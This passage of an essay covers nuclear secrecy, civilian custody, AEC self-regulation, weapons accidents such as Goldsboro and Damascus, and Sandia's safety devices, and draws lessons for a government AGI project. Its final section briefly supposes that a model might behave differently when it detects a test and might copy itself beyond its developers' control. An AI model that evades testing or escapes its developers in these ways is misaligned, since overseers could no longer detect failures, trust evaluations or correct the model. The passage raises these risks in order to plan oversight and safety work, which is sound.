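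Compartmentalization looks better at Los Alamos than at Oak Ridge. Greenglass belonged to the technical staff whom Groves had kept out of the colloquium, and he could pass on only rough sketches. Fuchs, a theorist, saw much more. But he worked on implosion, so any rule that let him do his job would have let him know most of what he gave away. Everyday security was also poor. Night patrols collected about thirty unsecured documents a week. After the war Feynman opened a colleague's nine filing cabinets by guessing that the combination was 27-18-28, the first digits of the mathematical constant *e*. The cabinets held copies of the laboratory's secret documents.

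Secrecy worked better against Congress. Wellerstein points out that German spies probably could not have stopped the project, but Congress could have, by cutting its funding or forcing a public debate. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel, angry that officials would tell him nothing, threatened to strike down the project's budget and air the rumors he had heard. Secretary of War Henry Stimson still told him nothing, and Engel eventually backed down. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes Groves's own worry that leaks might "start a scientific battle which would end up in congress".

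Ord infers from the wartime leaks that a leading AI project would have little time for safety work before its rivals caught up, which weakens Aschenbrenner's hope that a government project could use some of its lead for safety. AI may also be easier to steal than a bomb. The Soviets still had to spend years building reactors and plants to make plutonium, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, needs only enough computers to run it.

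### The case for locking down an AGI project

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI say in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, and that researchers can pass on some valuable technical secrets in a ten-minute conversation. Aschenbrenner makes a similar charge in the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness*. For a national project, Harris and Harris want investigators to examine researchers' families and travel, monitor their communications and inspect their personal phones. They would also move the work to remote sites.

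Harris and Harris acknowledge that these secrecy measures slow research and frustrate researchers. The measures also make oversight harder, because only a small group can have the information behind the biggest decisions. Harris and Harris therefore want overseers to talk directly and constantly to the technical staff, and they want legal protection for whistleblowers. They report that private secrecy already causes a similar problem, since some labs use their policy teams to filter what the government hears. They also concede that a superintelligence data center would use too much energy to hide from China. A modern project could not keep its existence secret from its main rival, as Groves tried to do, and an attempt might mostly keep Americans uninformed.

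Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and found that secrecy had damaged deliberation about the plan. Some of the best-informed people had wanted more openness. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, argued in a top-secret memo of July 1944 that continued secrecy was a fallacy. He met Roosevelt and Churchill but persuaded neither. In July 1945, Teller declined to join a petition against using the bomb, but wrote that the one cause he felt entitled to pursue was lifting the secrecy on the broad issues.

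In *The Tragedy of the Einstein Letter and the Gaither Report*, Haydn Belfield (2022) warns that secrecy can also hide whether there is a race at all. Germany decided against a large bomb program in 1942, but the Manhattan Project's scientists went on believing that they were racing Hitler. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned the truth in late 1944, he resigned, and officials threatened him with deportation if he told his colleagues why. Something similar happened with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when secret American estimates predicted that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. A new estimate in June 1961 found that they had four, compared with about forty American ones, and the government classified it above Top Secret.

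Secrecy does not fully explain why these programs continued. A reader commenting on Belfield's essay points out that other scientists at Los Alamos could have known what Rotblat knew, but few of them quit. Belfield agrees that stopping a crash program is probably harder than not starting one, and notes that the United States did not slow its missile program in the early 1960s either. A deputy defense secretary had made the true balance public in October 1961. Belfield also accepts that some secrecy is justified.

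Harris and Harris are certain that a race to superintelligence has already begun. They offer some public evidence, such as a Chinese plan to invest a trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, though a country can build data centers without racing to superintelligence. Their section on how to slow China down is heavily blacked out, so the public has to take part of their case on trust.

### The 1946 Act and the custody of weapons

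The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred control of the bomb from the Army to a new agency, the AEC, run by five civilians whom the president chose and the Senate confirmed. The AEC took over the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories on January 1, 1947. The law also set up a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed", so Congress would no longer have to learn about the bomb from rumors, as Engel had.

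But the same law made secrecy permanent. It created the category of Restricted Data, which covered the design of weapons, the production of their nuclear materials and the use of those materials for power. Such information was secret from the moment it existed, without any official having to classify it, until the AEC released it. The joint committee's members could learn a good deal but could not freely tell other legislators or voters, so civilian control rested on a small number of people.

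The law also gave the AEC custody (physical possession) of the weapons and their nuclear cores unless the president ordered otherwise. The military objected, arguing that it had to train with the weapons it would use and that collecting them from another agency would waste time in an emergency. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, an official history of the commission's early years, dates the start of the dispute to the summer of 1947. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer the weapons to the armed forces. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, opposed the transfer, and Truman refused it because he did not want some lieutenant colonel deciding when to drop an atomic bomb.

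Truman relaxed his rule of civilian custody after war broke out in Korea in 1950. He let the Air Force keep bombs without their cores at bases abroad, and in 1951 he transferred nine cores as well. Eisenhower transferred far more. By the 1960s the military held nearly the whole stockpile, and in 1967 President Johnson gave it the rest of the finished weapons. Changes in bomb design also undermined civilian custody. Crews inserted the core of the first bombs shortly before use, so civilians could keep the core while the Air Force kept the rest. From the late 1950s engineers sealed the core inside the weapon, so custody could no longer be split this way.

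The president still had to authorize a launch, so civilians kept control over the use of the weapons after they lost possession of them. An AGI project could try a similar division, with a civilian agency holding the model's weights while the military sent it tasks. If custody of the bomb is a guide, pressure to end that arrangement would come in the first serious crisis.

### How the AEC policed itself

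Civilian control did not provide an independent check on safety. The AEC produced the nation's bombs. After a 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies, it also promoted reactors and decided whether they were safe enough to license. A strict safety ruling could therefore delay the commission's own program or discourage the industry it was supposed to build up.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began using secrecy to protect itself less than four months after it took over from the Manhattan Project. During and just after the war, doctors working with the Project had injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients to learn how the body handles it, apparently without telling them what it was. In April 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC sent a memo to Oak Ridge instructing officials to classify as secret, and not release, any document that mentioned experiments on humans and "might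 have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments reported on the memo in 1995.

Haywood gave embarrassment and lawsuits as his reasons, which had nothing to do with Soviet spies. He was an Army officer, and the commission had inherited much of the Manhattan Project's staff along with its plants. The five civilians who led the commission did not change the staff's habits. In later years, secrecy kept even weapons safety engineers from seeing accident reports.

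By the early 1970s, the AEC's conflicting duties had lost it much of the public's confidence. Congress abolished the commission in a 1974 law that took effect in January 1975. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian reactors. The weapons plants went to a separate agency and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy, which continued to judge the safety of its own plants. Congress did not create an outside body to oversee their safety until 1988, when it established the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board after reports of contamination and aging equipment at several sites.

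According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), the board's five members must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Energy Department has to let the board into its plants and respond to its recommendations, but does not have to accept them. Congress had separated the regulator from the operator for nuclear power 14 years earlier. The weapons program, which is the closer parallel to a secret AGI project, got only an advisory board.

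### Who decided how much nuclear risk was acceptable

Some critics of AI companies view this period more favorably. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that "broad democratic deliberations" largely determined how much risk American safety-critical systems, including nuclear ones, could impose on people. It says that elected representatives, regulators and experts all took part, whereas AI developers now set their own limits and justify them by citing a supposed arms race with China.

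The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was a civilian agency, but it still withheld information the public needed to deliberate about the risk of reactor accidents. In 1964 and 1965, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory updated an earlier study of the worst possible reactor accident and estimated that it could kill as many as 45,000 people. The AEC did not publish the update, and the public saw it only in 1973, after critics had invoked the Freedom of Information Act.

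Khlaaf and Myers West rely heavily on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial reactors. As an example of a Cold War limit, they quote his proposal that nuclear power should cause at most 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year in a population of a million, and that designers should aim for much less. They give this lower target both as 10⁻⁸ and as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million. Starr also described the target as about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. Risk analysts commonly put that risk at around one in a million a year, which would make 10⁻⁸ the correct figure. Either way, this was an engineer's recommendation, not a decision by voters or their representatives.

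Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave society to decide which ones to accept. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission came closer to this in the 1980s, when it asked for public comment before adopting its safety goals. Khlaaf and Myers West make a stronger case about the present. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious developer was pulling ahead. But a military AGI project would not obviously do better by Starr's standard. He believed that military organizations, like autocracies, give too much weight to their own survival and too little to the harm done to individuals.

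### Safeguards for a government AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks what would make a government AGI project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should build AGI. Her most important proposal is a civilian board of technical experts, to which Congress would grant binding authority by law. Before training a larger model or using one inside the project, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step was safe enough. The most consequential steps would need more than a simple majority.

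The binding authority of Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed civilian board would fix the main weakness of the 1988 board, whose advice the Energy Department can decline. The proposed board would also improve on 1945, when four physicists without a vote advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb. The AEC's commissioners were civilians with binding authority, but they were also responsible for producing the weapons, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse's board would judge safety without running the project. Finding members could be hard, because the project might already have hired most of the people who understood the technology.

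She also wants protected dissent. A panel from outside an employee's chain of command would rule on the employee's complaint, under a process modeled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a stand-in could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous. Even junior staff could briefly halt a training run. These protections might have helped a scientist who doubted the ignition calculation. They would have done less for Rotblat, who objected to the project's purpose, and nothing for the workers at Oak Ridge, who did not know enough about the project to object to it.

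An audit might have helped there. Segrè and Feynman did roughly what a good auditor does when they walked through the plant knowing things its staff did not. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes one team to audit whether the project follows its safety rules and whether the rules work, and another to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. The second team would have no part in deciding whether to proceed, so its members would have less reason than the AEC's staff did to prefer a reassuring answer.

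Secrecy of the kind in the 1947 memo is harder to guard against. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the auditors could work like a federal inspector general, whose reports go to Congress and then to the public, minus anything that would endanger national security. But Haywood's memo shows how easily officials can stretch such an exception to cover lawsuits and bad publicity. The auditors would also need the power to challenge classification decisions.

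## Weapons accidents and the fight over safety devices

Secrecy also kept the engineers responsible for nuclear weapons safety from learning about many accidents. While researching *Command and Control* (2013), Eric Schlosser used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain a Pentagon document listing about 1,000 accidents and incidents with nuclear weapons between July 1957 and March 1967. He showed it to Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, who had been top safety engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designed the weapons' electrical and safety systems. *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023) reports that neither had seen the document before and that they had never heard of many of the events.

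Schlosser spent six years on the book, reading declassified records and interviewing weapons designers and people who were at the accidents. He argues that the arsenal was too complicated for anyone to control fully, that officials hid how often things went wrong, and that luck helps explain why no weapon exploded by accident. Schlosser writes that suppressing the truth gave a small elite "tremendous, largely unchecked power" (quoted in Blair, 2014). Wellerstein (2014) says in *Accidents and the bomb* that he expected exaggeration but found very few outright errors.

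### Always and never

A nuclear weapon has to explode every time the president orders it and at no other time. Engineers can meet either demand fairly easily, but The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety* explains that meeting both is very hard, because every safety device is one more part that can fail when the order comes. For example, a safety device in the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile turned out to keep the warhead from firing at all.

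Military commanders usually cared more about "always". They had to deter a Soviet attack that might give them only minutes to respond, and a dud would leave its target standing. In February 1959 General Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command and its nuclear bombers, called an accidental detonation "extremely remote" and asked for a balance between safety and "weapon reliability and quick reaction time". The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes a Sandia study from the same month, apparently by the physicist Carl Carlson, that called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". Carlson accepted that a useful weapon could never be perfectly safe, but warned that people might mistake an accident for the start of a war. He also asked the Pentagon to tell the AEC about every accident. Wellerstein explains that the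 Air Force instead eventually stopped telling Sandia's engineers about every accident.

The engineers who knew the circuits were less confident than the officers who handled the finished bombs. Wellerstein compares this to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's "certainty trough". The people who build a technology know how it could fail, and outsiders distrust it, but its committed users see only the final test results and feel sure. Pride also played a part. The National Security Archive (2022) reports that when Sandia managers called one of their safety devices a "goofproofer", Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

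Sealed-in cores made the disagreement more serious in the late 1950s. If an older bomb crashed without its core, only its chemical explosives could go off. With the core already inside, safety depended on the bomb's circuits and the design of its explosives. The military was also taking over custody of the weapons, so the people who best understood the new danger no longer held them.

### Goldsboro, 1961

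On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed. It was on airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air in case of a Soviet attack. Two hydrogen bombs fell out, each with a yield of about 4 megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, uses a Sandia review from 1987 to reconstruct what happened to one of them:

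1. The twisting of the plane pulled out a safety pin that the crew would normally have removed with a cord from the cockpit.
2. As the bomb fell from its bay, a cable came loose and a generator began supplying the bomb with power.
3. Pressure switches closed, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries for the firing circuit came on.
4. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

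The signal did not reach the detonators because one more switch had stayed in the safe position. That switch needed a 28-volt signal from the cockpit. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a major catastrophe, KVPR (2013) reported. Jones counted four safety mechanisms on the bomb. One did not work in the air, and the plane's breakup defeated two others. Jones thought an electrical short could have defeated the last one too, according to Global News.

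The switch prevented an explosion, as it was meant to, which allows a kinder view. But according to an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein quotes, this type of switch had operated unintentionally in some thirty other incidents. The other bomb's parachute failed to open, and the impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts that the firing signal would have needed. The cords that pulled the pins were already a known problem. Power had proposed scrapping them in 1959, and the National Security Archive notes that a program to remove them was under way when the plane crashed.

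### Damascus, 1980

On the evening of September 18, 1980, two airmen entered a Titan II missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, to add nitrogen to one of the missile's tanks after a warning signal showed low pressure. This was a routine job (Fourmilab's *Reading List*, 2014). Air Force rules called for a different wrench from the one they used, but it was not at hand and the team was running late. A heavy socket came off the wrench, fell down the silo, bounced and punctured a fuel tank.

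The missile's fuel and its oxidizer, the chemical that lets the fuel burn without air, ignite on contact. As the fuel drained out, the tank could collapse under the weight above it and let the two mix. Nobody had planned for such a leak. The Air Force evacuated the area and sent for specialists. About eight hours after the puncture, the fuel vapor exploded. The blast killed one airman, injured 21 other people and threw the nine-megaton warhead into a ditch. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) reports that searchers recovered the warhead intact and that it released no radioactive material.

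Shortcuts like the wrench are common wherever rules are cumbersome, so the Air Force could have expected one eventually. Its response probably did little to encourage staff to report the next one. According to Rocky Flats Facts' *Nuclear Weapons and Safety*, key men at the scene received both reprimands and medals for heroism, and the system focused more on punishing errors than on fixing their causes. Staff who expect a reprimand have good reason not to report a shortcut, though the 1991 INSAG report treats such reporting as part of safety culture.

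### What the accident counts measure

The Pentagon's official list contains 32 Broken Arrows between 1950 and 1980. It counts events, including unauthorized launches, fires, chemical explosions, radioactive contamination and the loss of a weapon. A study that Sandia commissioned found that about 1,200 weapons were involved in "significant" incidents and accidents between 1950 and March 1968. The London Review of Books gives this figure as the number of incidents, but a single incident could involve many weapons. Schlosser describes one in which lightning struck a transport plane carrying nine warheads. From records he obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, he counted at least 700 events involving 1,250 weapons over the same period. Kelly's *When the Eastern Seaboard Nearly Became a Fallout Zone* quotes this count from the Guardian's report.

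The official list is also a poor guide to how close the country came to a nuclear explosion. By Schlosser's count, 16 of the 32 accidents could not have caused one, because the bomb was not fully assembled or had no nuclear core in it. In March 1958 a bomber accidentally dropped a bomb behind Walter Gregg's house in Mars Bluff, South Carolina. Its chemical explosives blew a 35-foot crater, but the core was not inside. The list leaves out a more dangerous accident in January 1961 at Lakenheath, an air base in England, where fire engulfed a hydrogen bomb mounted under a fighter plane. Firefighters put it out before the explosives could go off. Drollette reports that Schlosser accuses the American and British governments of denying the accident happened.

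Defenders of the arsenal point out that none of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear explosion. To see how much this proves, suppose that the accidents were independent and that each had the same chance p of causing one. The chance of 32 accidents without an explosion is then (1 − p)³². Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest value of p that the record leaves reasonably open:

(1 − p)³² = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 0.09

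With 95% confidence, the record rules out only a chance of nuclear explosion above about 9% per accident. At 9%, 32 accidents would cause about three nuclear explosions on average. Leaving out the 16 accidents that could not have caused one raises the bound to about 17%. Treating each of the 1,200 weapons as a trial lowers it to about 0.25% per weapon, but many of those incidents were minor, and weapons on the same plane were not independent of one another.

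The government had set itself a far stricter standard. In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon with the AEC, wrote that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a fire or crash (quoted in Wolfgang 2012, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*). Proving the one-in-a-million figure from experience alone would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion. Fred Iklé, an analyst who later held senior government posts, said that the past safety record "means nothing for the future". That slightly overstates the problem, since the record does rule out very high risks, but it was a limited guide to future risk because the weapons and the way the military used them kept changing.

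### How the safety devices work

Laboratory tests could not prove the one-in-a-million figure either. Wolfgang estimates that engineers would have to test tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the weapons would ever need. Contractors relied instead on fault trees, which are diagrams that trace how small failures could combine into a large one. Some contractors calculated risks as low as one in a hundred billion. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) recalls dismissing such figures because nobody could have had the data to support them. When his staff analyzed a sample circuit, supposedly for an electric stove, they found far too many possible failures to check.

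Sandia's tests then showed that the plastic around a bomb's circuits could char in a fire and start to conduct electricity, so a fire might connect a battery to the firing circuit. Until then, engineers had assumed that a fire would melt the solder in the circuits and leave the bomb a dud. By mid-1969 the safety group had stopped trying to predict everything a burning bomb might do and planned to design a few parts whose behavior in a fire it could predict.

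In the resulting design, a barrier encloses the parts needed to fire the weapon and keeps out stray electricity. Electricity can pass through the barrier only at a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that works like a combination lock. The switch lets electricity through only after it receives a set pattern, often of 24 pulses, that a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. In most versions, a single wrong pulse locks it. Inside the barrier is a weak link, a part that the weapon cannot fire without and that should fail in a fire before the heat destroys the strong link or the barrier. Often this is the capacitor that stores electricity for the detonators, which fails early because it is made of material that melts at a fairly low temperature.

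Most weapons with this design have two strong links, one after the other. If each has a one in a thousand chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

which is one in a million. Engineers can realistically test a claim of one in a thousand. But the multiplication works only if the same accident is unlikely to defeat both switches, and Plummer and Greenwood concede that lack of space sometimes kept designers from making the two fully independent.

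One-point safety is a standard for accidents in which a fire or impact sets off a bomb's chemical explosives directly. These explosives must squeeze the core evenly from all sides to cause a nuclear explosion. If they go off at a single point, they should blow the core apart with almost no nuclear yield. The standard allows at most the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. Some early American designs did not meet this standard. The standard would not have helped at Goldsboro, where the signal on impact would have fired all the detonators together, as in an attack.

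Permissive action links, coded locks that engineers developed in the early 1960s, prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. They protect against thieves, rogue officers and unreliable allies more than against fires, and Elliott traces most such controls to political worries rather than accidents. Their protection also depends on the people who set the codes. Schlosser reports that the Air Force, which resented a coded switch on its Minuteman missiles, set the code at every site to 00000000. The Air Force has denied this.

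### Peurifoy's campaign

Peurifoy became head of weapon development at Sandia in 1973. After reading the accident reports available to him, he concluded that the country was "living on borrowed time". He could require the new devices in new designs, but the military already had thousands of older weapons. When he proposed refitting them in February 1974, other Sandia executives objected that this would imply the laboratory had been wrong about safety for years. An AEC general heard his case in April and did nothing.

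That autumn Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, signed a letter warning the AEC that seven types of weapons carried by aircraft needed to be retired or fitted with new safety devices. Senior officials had now been told of the problem. One of the seven was a nine-megaton bomb with the same basic design as the warhead later blown out of the silo at Damascus.

The Pentagon and the AEC mostly stalled. Sandia's engineers took charred circuit boards to their briefings, and Donald Cotter, a former Sandia engineer who had become a senior Pentagon official, reacted angrily, according to the National Security Archive. Other officials reasoned that they could order more studies and wait for newer designs, since no weapon had exploded by accident. The record was far too short to support that conclusion. In 1979 the Pentagon accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle, but some of the most worrying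 weapons remained in service.

In 1988 a federal panel found that attention to safety had waned. Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn the following year, and Glenn took the matter to the energy secretary. The Washington Post made the dispute public in 1990, with Peurifoy as a key source. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney then banned bombers on peacetime alert from carrying a short-range missile whose warhead Sandia had long distrusted. The House Armed Services Committee had asked three physicists led by Sidney Drell to investigate, and that December they recommended the new devices for the whole stockpile. They also recommended explosives that would not go off in a crash or fire, to keep accidents from scattering plutonium.

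Sixteen years had passed since Fowler's letter. The end of the Cold War helped, because the military no longer needed to keep so many weapons on alert. In 1998, Plummer and Greenwood wrote that the oldest weapons still lacked the new kind of strong link. Peurifoy told Schlosser that he regretted not having been braver.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Schlosser's argument owes much to the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Backups can make matters worse by adding more parts that interact. Research on aircraft carriers and air traffic control led to a more optimistic view, high-reliability theory, which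 holds that organizations can run dangerous systems safely for long periods if their leaders put safety first, build in backups, train people constantly and learn from mistakes.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The Strategic Air Command should have fit high-reliability theory, since it had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. But Sagan found a long series of near misses that fit Perrow's theory better. *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2018) gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis. On October 26, 1962, the Air Force launched an unarmed test missile from Vandenberg in California while it was preparing the other missiles there for war. Soviet observers could have mistaken the test for an attack.

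Backups could also create danger. The Air Force kept a B-52 flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs on board. If one had exploded and destroyed the radar, commanders in the United States might have thought an attack had begun.

Sagan concluded that the lack of a disaster was due less to "good design than good fortune" (quoted in the London Review of Books). The evidence does not really settle the argument, because Perrow's theory includes no date by which a disaster must happen. But high-reliability theory depends on leaders who learn from mistakes, and Peurifoy's experience at the Pentagon is hard to reconcile with that.

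Other writers think Schlosser and Sagan worry too much. The political scientist John Mueller considers fears of nuclear accidents unjustified, and the historian Gerard DeGroot, reviewing Schlosser's book, wrote that the system for preventing them "works". The United States built about 70,000 nuclear weapons, and none has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. Schlosser himself partly credits the laboratories' engineers and military discipline for this record.

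In the debate over a government AGI project, a better defense of the state is that people it paid found the flaws in its nuclear weapons and invented the remedies. A subsidiary of AT&T ran Sandia for decades as a contractor, but public money paid for the research and a Pentagon official set the 1968 standards. But the government then took sixteen years to act on its engineers' most urgent warning.

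### Whether AI would leave near misses

In published notes on Schlosser's book, an AI safety researcher took some encouragement from the government's willingness to spend billions of dollars on security and to accept codes and two-person rules that made the arsenal harder to use. The researcher considered these measures slower than ideal, but more substantial than anything AI developers now do to secure their systems. The researcher also suggested that technical safety work matters even when hardly anyone hears about it, and that a written warning can sway an official who might later take the blame.

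Sandia's engineers could learn a great deal from weapons accidents because most stopped short of disaster and left wreckage to examine. AI developers have also had near misses, including the unauthorized access that several labs disclosed in 2026. They have one advantage over Sandia's engineers, who could not repeat an accident such as the Goldsboro bomber crash. AI developers can save a record of what a model did and run the same model again thousands of times.

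But if Häggström is right that a capable model may act differently when it detects a test, its developers could miss the kind of warnings that Sandia had and mistake their absence for safety. They might also have no chance to study the most serious failure, if a model copied itself beyond their control and kept acting. Near misses are also useful only to engineers who hear about them. If a government project classified its incident reports as tightly as the Air Force did, the people best able to fix its models might never see those reports.
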